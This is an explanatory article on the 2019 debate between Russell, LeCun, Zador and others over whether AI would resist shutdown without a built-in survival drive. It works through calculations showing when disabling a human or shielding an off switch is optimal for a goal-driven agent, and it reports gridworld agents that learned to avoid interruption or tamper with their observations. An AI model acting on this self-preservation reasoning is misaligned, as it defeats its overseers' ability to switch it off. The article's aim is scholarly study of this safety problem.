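# Machine-learning skeptics' replies to Stuart Russell and Human Compatible in 2019

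## Who took part in the 2019 dispute, and what was it about?

In September and October 2019, several prominent researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) argued about whether a machine pursuing a fixed goal might resist shutdown even if nobody had given it a wish to survive. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that a sufficiently capable machine would. Viking published his book on the problem, *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, in the United States on 8 October. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, thought the danger could arise only if engineers were astonishingly careless. He had just made his case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American essay he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. Most of the argument took place in the comments under LeCun's Facebook post about the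 essay, and by the end of October it had reached the opinion pages of the New York Times.

The people who disagreed with Russell doubted that a machine would turn against people by accident. They were not skeptical of AI itself, which LeCun had spent a career building, and most of them agreed that it would do some harm, for instance through weapons or lost jobs.

### The participants

Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley and co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, for many years the field's most widely used textbook. The method of building AI that he criticized in 2019 was the one the textbook had taught to a generation of students.

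LeCun, also a professor at New York University, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep neural networks. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, joined the Facebook thread and acted somewhat like a moderator, pressing LeCun for answers and summing up both sides. Their views on the dangers of AI later diverged widely. Fortune (2023) reported that by June 2023 Bengio felt "lost" at seeing AI turn into a possible threat, while LeCun called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous".

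Zador, who works at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, contributed the biology in the essay and defended it in the thread. Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist who led IBM's work on AI ethics, asked in the thread why anyone would build a machine that did not share human values. But she also called value alignment (making a machine's objective match what people want) fundamental and still a research challenge, which put her closer to Russell than her question suggests. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, published her own book on AI for general readers that October. She joined the dispute last, with a newspaper article, and does not appear in the surviving thread.

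### The ideas in dispute

An *objective*, or objective function, is the quantity that engineers build or train a machine to maximize. The objective of a program that picks posts for a social media feed might be the number of times users click.

A *built-in drive* is a goal that evolution has put directly into an animal, or a designer directly into a machine. Hunger is an example, since nobody has to reason their way to wanting food. LeCun calls such goals "hardwired".

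An *instrumental goal* is one that an agent pursues only because it helps with something else. GreaterWrong's explainer *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of plane tickets. Passengers buy tickets because they want to get somewhere, but a naive observer who saw that everybody on an aircraft had one might conclude that passengers enjoy buying tickets.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that many different objectives give an agent the same instrumental goals. For example, nearly all people could use more money, whether they want to travel, raise children or collect stamps. For machines, the goals usually proposed are staying switched on and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro introduced the idea in a 2008 paper, "The Basic AI Drives", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a general thesis in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). Bostrom also presented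 the *orthogonality thesis* there, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought both theses to a wide readership.

Both sides in 2019 had already encountered the argument that a machine with a goal should try to avoid being turned off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced it to the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess. The machine plays no chess once somebody turns it off, so it should try to prevent that. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic but that very smart people kept disputing it, and he recalled audience members standing up, red in the face, to object.

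The claim covers most objectives, not all of them, and it does not require the machine to have a separate survival drive. It also does not predict what engineers will build. As GreaterWrong notes, they might build a machine that is an exception, but the claim is that they would have to do so deliberately. Much of the 2019 disagreement arose because Russell was usually talking about what follows from a given objective, while LeCun was talking about what sensible people would actually build.

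Russell calls the usual way of making AI the *standard model*. People choose a fixed objective, and the machine optimizes it as though it were all they wanted. For example, a route planner designed only to minimize driving time will send trucks past a primary school if that is the quickest way to the motorway, because its objective doesn't include the children's safety.

*Human Compatible* argues that this model must be abandoned. Russell set out the core of the argument that October in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a magazine article drawn from one chapter. He wrote that people cannot specify an objective completely and correctly, and cannot foresee the harm a machine will do by pursuing an incorrect one on a global scale with superhuman ability. They also could not count on switching it off, because a machine much more intelligent than they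 are would have anticipated this and acted to prevent it, since it would fail at its objective if it were off. Russell proposes making machines uncertain about their objective. A machine should aim to satisfy human preferences, begin without knowing what they are, and learn about them from what people do. Leigh Bureau's summary of the book describes the promised result as machines that are "provably deferential and provably beneficial". The book does not depend on a date for superhuman AI, and Russell regards the uncertainty about timing as a reason to start early.

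### The quarrel before 2019

LeCun and Russell had disagreed about this for some years. In a 2015 interview for the BBC's *Intelligent Machines*, a reporter asked LeCun about warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking that AI might destroy humanity. LeCun disagreed, saying that humans find it hard to picture an intelligent being without human failings because they know no intelligent beings except themselves. People want to preserve themselves and to reproduce, and they need food, which leads them to want power. He said those drives are in our brains, but there was "absolutely no reason to build robots that have the same kind of drives".

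Russell replied to LeCun in Maureen Dowd's long Vanity Fair article about Musk and AI, published in spring 2017 (Fortune, 2017). He called LeCun's view "simply and mathematically false". He argued that a robot told to fetch the coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", so any goal gives it a reason to keep itself running. He added, "People have explained this to LeCun in very simple terms."

Two and a half years later, LeCun pasted the passage into the Facebook thread and complained that Russell had called him stupid. The word is not in the passage, though it is easy to see why he read it that way. He wrote that he understood instrumental convergence perfectly well, but thought it would matter only in "a fantasy world" where people were clever enough to design superintelligent machines yet foolish enough to give them idiotic objectives with no safeguards.

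LeCun and Russell were partly addressing different questions. LeCun told the BBC about the drives that engineers have reason to install, while Russell was rebutting a claim about how machines will behave. A machine built without a survival drive could still act to protect itself, so the coffee example does not contradict LeCun's BBC remark as he made it. It does contradict a stronger statement by LeCun, which Russell quotes in the October 2019 article, that AIs will not have such destructive emotions "unless we build these emotions into them". Russell answers that the machine will have them anyway, as subgoals of whatever objective it is given.

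### September and October 2019

Scientific American published the essay on its blog network on 26 September, according to LeCun's author page there, twelve days before *Human Compatible* came out in the United States. Zador and LeCun argue that animals acquired a survival instinct through natural selection and that machines, which never went through natural selection, need not have one. They mention neither the book nor Russell, and the machines they name are the fictional HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Skynet from *The Terminator*. The essay does not contain the words "instrumental goal", and it is neither a review of the book nor an answer to Russell's argument in particular.

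The dispute with Russell began in the comments after LeCun posted the essay on Facebook. A commenter named Elliot Olds objected that the people who worry about power-seeking AI expect power and survival to be instrumental goals, and said he had never seen LeCun address the point. Russell supported Olds and restated the coffee-robot example as a small mathematical model in which the robot disables a human who might switch it off. Bengio asked LeCun what he thought of that. LeCun replied with five numbered reasons not to worry and his complaint about Vanity Fair, and the discussion continued. Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio* dates the thread to the end of September. Nobody in the surviving copies mentions *Human Compatible* by title, though Bengio praises the approach that Russell recommends in it.

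On 4 October Ben Pace, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, posted a transcript of the debate thread. *Human Compatible* came out on 8 October, and Russell made the book's case in a New York Times op-ed the same day. Two days later The Next Web covered the thread in *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019), printing LeCun's five reasons and thanking Pace for putting the debate in one place.

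In his magazine article, Russell accused his field of "various forms of denial" and listed many deniers, including LeCun. Andrew Ng, another leading figure in machine learning, had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that if astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start work. He attributed much of the resistance to tribalism, an instinct to defend AI against what looked like an attack on it. That is a guess about motives, and it doesn't show that any particular skeptic was wrong.

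Mitchell's op-ed appeared in the New York Times on 31 October. Unlike Zador and LeCun, she named both Russell and *Human Compatible*, and she raised a different objection. She doubted that a machine could be generally intelligent without the common sense and values that would stop it from carrying out an instruction in a monstrous way. Another skeptic, David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, had already criticized the book on partly similar grounds in a review for Nature on 2 October.

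### The record of the thread

Most people who know the Facebook exchange know it through Pace (2019), *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The forum's mirror site, GreaterWrong (2019), dates the post to 4 October. Pace wrote that he had copied the conversation for posterity, had "improved formatting for clarity and fixed some typos", and would make changes if anyone he quoted asked him to. The wording may therefore differ slightly from the original.

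A second copy on Parlons Futur, a personal blog, provides a partial check on Pace's version. Where the two overlap, they agree almost word for word. The blogger seems to have worked from Facebook rather than from Pace, because the blog has at least one misspelling ("uncertainy") that Pace's version lacks. The blog also includes comments that Pace left out, among them a short exchange in which LeCun argues that heat and the speed of light limit how much computing fits into a given space, but it omits Rossi's comments entirely. The conversation continued after the exchanges in both copies. LeCun later shared Pace's post on Facebook, where Zador argued the matter further with Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk.

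Pace's copy is the main source for which arguments went unanswered in 2019, but a missing reply in it is weak evidence that someone had no answer, since he may have just stopped reading. The comments have no timestamps, and people replied late or to several others at once. At one point LeCun told Russell that it was "not clear whether you are referring to my comment or Tony's". Both copies end with the same comment, in which Bengio warns LeCun that as machines and organizations become more powerful, their mistakes will do more harm and leave less time to react, and neither copy includes a reply from LeCun.

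## What did Zador and LeCun argue in "Don't Fear the Terminator"?

The Scientific American essay is fewer than a thousand words long and makes one main argument. Zador and LeCun think people fear a machine takeover because they confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. They find the confusion understandable in a primate, since intelligence helped our often violent ancestors to gain status and leave offspring. In a machine, they argue, the two come apart. Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

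1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means and not the goal.
2. Animals have drives to survive, and some have drives to dominate, because natural selection favored those drives.
3. AI systems did not pass through natural selection.
4. So AI systems have no such drives, and their intelligence will serve whatever goals people set.
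5. So an AI is unlikely to take over the world by accident.

The last step also requires the assumption that a machine would try to take over only if it had a drive to survive or dominate. Zador and LeCun don't state this assumption, and Russell denies it.

Zador and LeCun's conclusion is limited to accidental takeover, and they see other dangers in AI. They think people will almost certainly turn it into weapons. They cite a prediction that AI may in the long run displace 47 percent of jobs in the United States, and they expect inequality to grow unless governments adopt new fiscal policies. They allow that armies of superintelligent robots might fight World War III, but under human command, so that "we will have only ourselves to blame". These dangers worry them more than an accidental takeover does, and they complain that talk of the Terminator is a distraction.

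That ranking can't support the argument, because it already assumes that a takeover is unlikely. The list of greater worries also includes "unknown unknowns", the risks that nobody anticipates in a new technology. An accidental takeover would presumably be one of these, so it is strange to rank them as a separate, greater worry.

### Zador's research on instinct

The emphasis on instinct reflects Zador's own work. In *A critique of pure learning*, published a month before the essay, Zador (2019) argued that most animal behavior is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and pups raised by a mother of another species still dig like their biological parents.

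Zador argues that animals don't have time to learn everything. They must solve the "four Fs" (feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating), some within only a few days. If one species performs at 98 percent of its adult level at birth, while a competitor starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up, the first will win, other things being equal, because more of its young survive and it reproduces sooner. The genome is far too small to list every connection in a brain, so it contains compressed rules for wiring one. Zador calls this compression the "genomic bottleneck".

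Zador's paper is partly an argument with LeCun, who had compared intelligence to a cake made mostly of unsupervised learning, which means finding patterns in unlabeled data. Zador thought that even a very clever unsupervised method could not explain what newborn animals do. So he and LeCun disagreed about how much animals learn, but agreed that animals' basic drives came from evolution.

Somebody who studies brains this way sees the survival instinct as a product of evolution. Genes specify its circuits, and natural selection preserved those genes. An artificial neural network has no such evolutionary history, so it is natural to ask where its fear of death would come from.

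But one of Zador's examples also suggests an answer, which is that even animals acquire some goals by learning how to satisfy other goals. A fruit-eating animal may be born with a tendency to look for trees, he writes, but it has to learn where the local fruit groves are. Evolution gave the animal its hunger and its interest in trees, but the animal acquires the goal of reaching one particular grove because it is hungry and has found fruit there before.

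### Elephants, orangutans and testosterone

Zador and LeCun use other intelligent animals to question the link between intelligence and dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. The males live in looser groups and often fight, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are mostly solitary, and while males sometimes fight over females, the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

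The comparison between the sexes is reasonable. Male and female elephants presumably have similar intelligence but behave very differently, so intelligence alone can't cause the fights. This supports the claim that intelligence doesn't come with a goal.

It doesn't help much with the rest of the argument. Every animal in the comparison is a product of natural selection and has a survival instinct, so none of them can show how an intelligent agent behaves without one. And the dominance in these examples is rank among members of the same species, usually with mating at stake. Russell is worried about something more like what happens between species. In his October article Russell mentions chimpanzees and other animals that survive "only because we deign to allow it". He has elsewhere called this the gorilla problem: the gorillas' future now depends on a more intelligent relative. People who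 clear an orangutan's forest to plant oil palms have no wish to outrank the orangutan, and their testosterone doesn't explain much either. They want the land. (LeCun brought up orangutans again on Facebook, to argue that instrumental drives are weak.)

Zador and LeCun also cite Isaac Asimov. They write that he understood that intelligence can serve any goal people choose, and so proposed his First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The law is an example of a goal that designers might set. But the essay leaves out Asimov's Third Law, which requires a robot to protect its own existence as long as this doesn't conflict with the other two laws. His robots therefore have a survival drive because their makers gave them one. Many of his plots also depend on the laws conflicting or producing results that nobody intended, which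 makes him an awkward authority for the view that setting the goals is enough to make AI safe.

### Does the conclusion follow?

According to the essay's subtitle, AI "never needed to evolve, so it didn't develop the survival instinct". Alexander Turner, who spent the summer of 2019 trying to prove mathematically that instrumental convergence exists, later objected to this reasoning. Writing as TurnTrout in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, he pointed out that even if evolution always produces a survival instinct, something that didn't evolve could still have one.

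Turner called the mistake affirming the consequent, but its correct name is denying the antecedent. If it rains, the street gets wet; it has not rained; therefore the street is dry. The reasoning fails because a burst pipe would also wet the street. (Affirming the consequent goes the other way, from a wet street to the conclusion that it must have rained.)

The essay therefore doesn't prove its conclusion, but it is a short opinion piece and is more fairly read as defending a reasonable expectation. Machines did not evolve by natural selection, the one cause of survival drives that everybody accepts, so it is fair of Zador and LeCun to ask what else would produce such a drive in a machine. Similarly, a doctor on an island with no mosquitoes is right not to expect malaria among people who have never left, unless the doctor learns of another possible source, such as imported blood. TurnTrout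 credits Zador and LeCun with a version of their question, which is why an objective chosen by people must be one that rewards seeking power.

"Don't Fear the Terminator" attributes the drive for self-preservation to evolution. It doesn't mention the other cause Steve Omohundro proposed in 2008, which is that an AI pursuing almost any goal would have reason to protect itself, because it couldn't achieve the goal if it were shut down. LeCun knew about this argument and could have said in the essay, as he did on Facebook, that it doesn't matter in practice.

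Zador and LeCun argue that intelligence by itself could no more create a drive to dominate than horns could. That seems right, but they never consider what intelligence does once it has a goal. They write only that it can "serve whatever goals we set for it" and do not discuss subgoals. Yet by their own definition, an intelligent machine applies what it knows in pursuit of a goal, and that is how instrumental goals arise.

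The same gap affects their opening example. They describe HAL, the computer in *2001*, as turning on the crew in an act of self-preservation. In the film, HAL gives a different reason, telling the astronaut Dave Bowman that the mission is too important for him to jeopardize. HAL may be lying, but if the line is taken at face value, HAL protects itself as a means to completing the mission, which is an instrumental goal and not a survival instinct.

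### Russell's answer in print

Before the essay appeared, Russell had already answered its argument in *Human Compatible* and in the October magazine article, where he addresses LeCun and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker.

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker had made almost the same case as Zador and LeCun, including the point about testosterone. He wrote that the fear that robots will enslave people confuses intelligence with motivation, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Human reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources, he argued, only because human intelligence is a product of natural selection, which is a competition. Pinker also addressed a separate fear that Zador and LeCun don't discuss, that a machine will do terrible damage while carrying out an innocent order, such as flooding a town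 to maintain the water level behind a dam. He dismissed this fear too, but for different reasons.

Russell quotes Pinker's complaint that people project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligent machines, and LeCun's remark that nobody needs to build in emotions such as self-preservation and jealousy. Russell treats both as the claim that everything will be fine if we leave out the dangerous drives. He replies that the drives will appear anyway, "as subgoals of any objective we do build in", regardless of the machine's gender.

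Russell's reply to the argument from evolution is good because it accepts nearly all of that argument. He agrees that intelligence doesn't determine goals, and defends Bostrom's orthogonality thesis in the same article. His case doesn't require machines to evolve or engineers to give them emotions. He disputes only the step from "nobody installed a survival drive" to "the machine will not act to survive", and he offers a second cause of self-preservation that the essay lacks.

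He does overstate it. "Any objective" is too strong, since a machine whose objective was to shut itself down promptly would have no reason to resist. LeCun's list also included jealousy, and Russell's reasoning gives no grounds for expecting a coffee robot to be jealous. The reasoning supports a narrower claim, that machines that plan ahead and understand that they can be switched off will often have a reason to prevent it. The article gives this reason in only a sentence or two. Russell worked it out on Facebook, with his small model of the coffee robot.

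### Zador's later view

Zador was less dismissive in the comments than in the essay. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he agrees with Bengio that value alignment is important and unsolved, but still calls the focus on killer robots a distraction.

Zador returned to the subject at length five years later in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways in which brain research might make AI safer. He was one of its fifteen authors and contributed the section on evolution. In it he discusses Bostrom's story of an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips. He includes the part missing from the 2019 essay, that the AI would prefer a world without humans because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paper clips. Zador calls the story a *reductio ad absurdum*, but he treats it as an extreme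 case of a real problem, which is that AI systems are bad at balancing several objectives at once.

Asimov reappears too, and fares worse. Zador now calls the Three Laws "appealing and intuitive, if naive". He imagines an engineer trying to train a robot on all three by adding them into a single formula:

L = β₁Law₁ + β₂Law₂ + β₃Law₃

Here L is the total penalty that training tries to reduce, and each β sets how much one law counts. Zador wrote in 2024 that practical experience suggests it would be very hard to find weights that satisfy every law in the right circumstances, and that one law would end up dominating the others. This difficulty complicates LeCun's main answer to Russell in 2019, which was that designers would simply add safeguard terms to the objective. Zador had agreed at the time with most of what LeCun wrote.

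Zador's treatment of evolution also changed. In the essay, he and LeCun traced dangerous drives to evolution and argued that machines are safer because they did not evolve. In 2024 he presented evolution as the source of a skill that machines lack. A thirsty zebra can decide whether to risk a drink at a water hole full of crocodiles, and he credits this ability to 500 million years of selection. He proposes training AI in stages that follow evolutionary history, from basic movement through encounters with predators and competitors to cooperation and tool use. He hopes the resulting systems would share enough with people for "AI domestication" to work, much as dogs learned to read human social cues.

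Zador never withdraws the 2019 conclusion that an accidental takeover is unlikely, so he hasn't joined Russell's side. But the two pieces are hard to reconcile. If fighting and fleeing gave animals their survival instincts, a curriculum with predators and competitors might well do the same for machines. Zador plans to replace random mutation with gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a neural network step by step, and human designers would choose the tasks. That gives people more control over what the machines become, but it doesn't guarantee that they will turn out like dogs.

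### Do machines really escape natural selection?

Since 2019 several researchers have disputed the essay's claim that AI does not pass through natural selection. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued that AI will undergo natural selection. The process requires only that individuals vary, that some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and that offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks thought AI systems in a competitive market would meet all three conditions, and that selection would make them selfish.

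In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich cite the essay as an example of the optimistic view and largely defend it against Hendrycks. They accept that AI development may meet the minimal conditions, but note that dog breeding does too. Because breeders decide which animals reproduce, they can select for docility, and AI companies have good commercial reasons to do the same. But they agree that AIs that "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision, could be a grave danger. On their account, the essay's premise depends on who controls the copying, which could change.

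Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this may change soon. In *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. They object to the comparison with domestic animals because farmers select for traits like fur color or the taste of milk, which don't affect their ability to control the animal, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which is what lets humans control other species.

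In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), Boudry replied that engineers have spent decades selecting chess computers for ability without finding them any harder to control. But chess programs are a poor test because they calculate over a board and its pieces and don't represent the power switch. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fell back on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty doesn't justify delaying cost-effective measures when the possible damage is serious or irreversible.

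Boudry's reply also restates the 2019 argument more rigidly than Zador and LeCun did. He writes that a desire for self-preservation or dominance must be programmed in directly or arise from thousands of generations of blind selection. His own account of language models suggests a third route. When a model produces deception or blackmail in a test, Boudry attributes this to training on text by humans, who do such things. He regards it as storytelling, not a real desire, but a machine can still pick up self-protective behavior this way without anyone programming it and without blind selection among machines. Boudry and Friederich had set aside instrumental convergence, the cause that Russell actually proposed, as outside the scope of their paper, and Boudry now calls it "weak and speculative".

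## Can a machine resist being switched off without a built-in survival instinct?

Elliot Olds, whose comment began the dispute on LeCun's page, gave the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible in the stock market. Olds wrote that it would resist shutdown, because shutdown would interfere with making money, and would try to become more powerful, because power would help it make more money. Nobody would have to give it a wish for survival or power. Olds allowed for an exception if people "do something special to counteract this".

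Russell supported Olds with a simple model of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. In this model, a "human" (Russell's quotation marks) might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he concluded that if there is any chance of shutdown, "however small", the robot "will necessarily press that button". It would do so without hatred, emotions or a survival instinct. He added that nobody could address this point, "because it's a simple mathematical observation".

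### The coffee robot's calculation

Russell called his example a "toy MDP". A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, define one by listing its parts:

- the states that the world can be in, and the probability of starting in each
- the actions that the agent can take
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action
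- the reward for each action in each state

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent got there. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an *optimal policy* has the highest expected reward.

Russell gave no numbers, but suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for everything else, and the person switches it off on the way with probability p. If the robot leaves the person alone, it delivers the coffee with probability 1 − p, which is also its expected reward. If it disables the person first, it is sure to deliver the coffee, so its expected reward is 1.

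If disabling the person doesn't reduce the robot's reward, it is therefore optimal for any p above 0. Even if the chance of shutdown is one in a million, pressing the button gains the robot an expected millionth of a coffee, and nothing offsets that gain because the reward doesn't include the person's welfare. The two policies earn the same expected reward only when p is exactly 0.

A machine can have a reason to resist shutdown even if neither evolution nor a designer gave it a survival drive. Russell's single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that such a drive is necessary, but it doesn't show that real machines will resist.

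Russell's "however small" holds only if pressing the button doesn't reduce the robot's reward. Engineers often make an agent value a later reward slightly less than an earlier one, by multiplying it by a discount factor for each step of delay. Suppose the factor is 0.99 and pressing the button delays the coffee by one step. Disabling the person is then worth 0.99. If p, the chance of shutdown, is 0.02, leaving the person alone is worth only 0.98, so the robot presses the button. If p is 0.005, leaving the person alone is worth 0.995, so the robot fetches the coffee without pressing it. The break-even point is a 1 percent chance of shutdown. Russell didn't mention discounting, and without it a delay doesn't reduce the reward, so his claim can hold for the model he described. But adding discounting, a small and ordinary change, makes the claim false for small risks.

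The example also assumes that the person might stop a robot that was about to succeed. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a paper Russell co-wrote, a robot that takes its reward for granted has an incentive to disable its off switch unless the human is perfectly rational. A perfectly rational person who wanted only coffee would never stop the robot on its way to get some, so p would be 0. Real people press switches by mistake and want things other than coffee.

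### An agent that learned to press the button

Two years before the Facebook thread, Leike and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built something very close to Russell's example. Their agent must cross a small grid representing a warehouse. The route leads through a narrow corridor, where people often need to stop the agent to keep it from hitting workers. When it enters a certain square there, it has a 50 percent chance of freezing until the episode ends. It can prevent this by taking a detour to step on a button. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step.

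According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points if nothing stops the agent, while the detour by the button takes 12 steps and earns 38. The detour would lose 4 points if nobody ever interrupted the agent. But a frozen agent keeps losing a point per step until the episode ends at step 100, so it finishes with about −100. With a 50 percent chance of interruption, the direct route earns an average of 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29, far less than the detour's 38. On these figures, the detour scores higher on average whenever the chance of interruption is above about 3 percent.

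Leike and colleagues trained two programs on this task for a million steps each, using reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward. One program, called A2C, had no survival instinct but learned to press the button because interruptions lowered its score.

The other program, Rainbow, didn't learn to avoid interruptions. When an interruption overrode one of its moves, Leike and colleagues had Rainbow learn from the move it actually made instead of the one it had chosen. Rainbow therefore learned as if it had made a useless move that it could avoid next time, so the interruption didn't count against the direct route. Both programs had the same rewards and the same off switch, and either would have earned more reward by pressing the button. Russell's mathematics identifies the policy that earns the most reward, but a trained machine may not find that policy.

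A machine may also accept shutdown without understanding it. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave the warehouse task to language models, and one moved straight onto the interruption square because it misidentified the square as an item to collect.

A2C could freeze many times in training and start again, so it didn't need to predict what freezing would do. Russell's robot, in a real kitchen, might get only one chance to learn what its off switch does, so it would have to predict that being off means no coffee. Russell was writing about machines that can make such predictions. A simple vacuum cleaner can't, so rewarding it for clean floors, however heavily, wouldn't lead it to guard its switch.

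Self-protection can also come from a reward that has even less to do with survival. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes game-playing agents rewarded for satisfying their curiosity. Death only returned them to the start of the game, but they learned to avoid it because the start had become too familiar to earn them much reward.

### Who says that's optimal?

Zador objected to Russell's claim that the robot does best by disabling the person. "Who says that's an optimal solution?" he asked. Calculation shows that it is optimal in Russell's model, but Zador was considering factors the model leaves out. He wrote that unless the robot is omnipotent, killing humans is risky because they will retaliate. Humans might also build "protector robots" solely to stop other robots from killing people, he added, and these would be at least as well armed as the coffee robots.

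To add retaliation to the calculation, let q be the probability that it prevents the robot from delivering the coffee. Disabling the person is now worth 1 − q, while leaving the person alone is still worth 1 − p, so disabling is optimal only when q is smaller than p. If the chance of shutdown is 2 percent and the chance of failure through retaliation is 10 percent, leaving the person alone is worth 0.98 and disabling the person is worth 0.90, so the robot does better to leave the person alone. Zador is right that a more realistic model can reverse the answer, and Russell's "necessarily" doesn't hold in that model.

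Retaliation lowers the robot's expected reward only if it comes before the coffee arrives. A threat to smash the robot the next morning would make no difference, because by then it would already have its reward. q depends on how strong the robot is compared with the people and protector robots opposing it, so Zador's objection works best for a robot that people can easily overpower. Russell was worried about machines much more capable than people, for which q might be very small.

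Zador also considers a much larger crime than Russell does. In Russell's example, the robot disables one person who might switch it off. Zador soon moves on to "destroying humanity" and a "genocide strategy", and concludes that the scenarios in which killing all humans is optimal are probably close to "a set of measure 0", a mathematical term for a set so small that a case picked at random has no chance of falling in it. He may be right about genocide, but Russell's robot only has to disable one person, and q can easily be smaller than p in that case.

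He then considered an omnipotent robot. It would have endless other ways to ensure its survival, he wrote, "like putting up an impenetrable forcefield around the off switch", and these would work just as well as killing. This shows that the robot needn't hurt anybody, but the person still couldn't turn it off. In the calculation, a force field that carries no penalty is worth 1, the same as disabling the person and more than 1 − p. Russell was plainly right to reply that a robot nobody can ever switch off "is also one of the things we are trying to avoid".

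The force field is a bigger problem for Zador's argument than he seems to have noticed. A robot will resist being switched off if even one method it can think of, such as locking the door, hiding or copying itself to another computer, would set back its goal less than the risk of shutdown does. A richer world exposes the robot to more dangers, as Zador says, but it also gives it more ways to avoid shutdown.

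One proposed way to keep a machine from resisting shutdown is to give it, when somebody shuts it down, the same reward it would have expected from staying on, so that it has no incentive either way. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) gives an example in which this works as long as avoiding the shutdown button leaves the machine worse off. If the machine can gain even slightly by putting the button's hardware to another use, it will avoid shutdown.

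Zador could have made a better case by arguing that a coffee robot might lower p, its risk of being switched off, simply by doing its job well, since people rarely switch off a machine that is bringing them what they want. If good service brought p close to zero, even a slight drawback to interfering with the switch would be enough to stop the robot from doing it. But this protects people only while they like what the robot is doing. They need an off switch mainly when they don't, and p is high at those times.

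Russell replied sarcastically, "Thanks for clearing that up", and asked whether 2 + 2 no longer equals 4 because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. He had claimed only that switching off the human is optimal "in the MDP as I defined it". He called Zador's solution "frankly terrifying" and supposed that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve.

Russell was right about his own model, and Zador had not found an error in it. But Zador had changed the assumptions because he doubted that Russell's were realistic, which is fair with a toy model. A correct calculation doesn't show that the assumptions behind it are realistic.

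Zador replied that a better comparison was finding X and Y such that X + Y = 4. A robot that kills to fetch coffee is like the answer X = 642, Y = −638. He wrote that it is a solution, but not "a particularly natural or likely or good" one, and that people think of it only because killing is one of the main solutions humans default to. He added that killing isn't a common solution in the natural world, and he doubted that it works well in the long run.

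Zador accepts Russell's result and asks how likely it is to matter, which is a better question. But his comparison with an equation is poor, because any two numbers that add up to 4 solve the equation equally well, whereas a Markov decision process ranks policies by their expected reward. In Russell's model, leaving the person alone earns less than disabling the person, so it isn't an optimal solution.

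A machine is also unlikely to avoid a solution because people find it unnatural. In another of the tests by Leike and colleagues, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes. Both A2C and Rainbow instead learned to get a high score by tampering with their own observations, which a gardener would probably not have thought of. To find out how often resisting shutdown helps a machine achieve its objective, someone would have to compare many possible worlds and objectives, and neither Russell nor Zador tried to do so in the thread.

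### Does the drive end when the coffee arrives?

The first of LeCun's five points was that "once the robot has brought you coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears", so you can turn it off. This implies that the robot had the instinct while it was fetching the coffee. LeCun was therefore accepting, at least for the sake of argument, that having a task can lead a machine to protect itself, a cause of self-preservation that he and Zador had left out of their essay.

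He is right that once the robot has delivered the coffee and received its reward of 1, it gains nothing more by staying on. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) gives the similar example of a chess program whose only purpose is to win. The program has a reason to avoid shutdown "during the game", and presumably none after checkmate.

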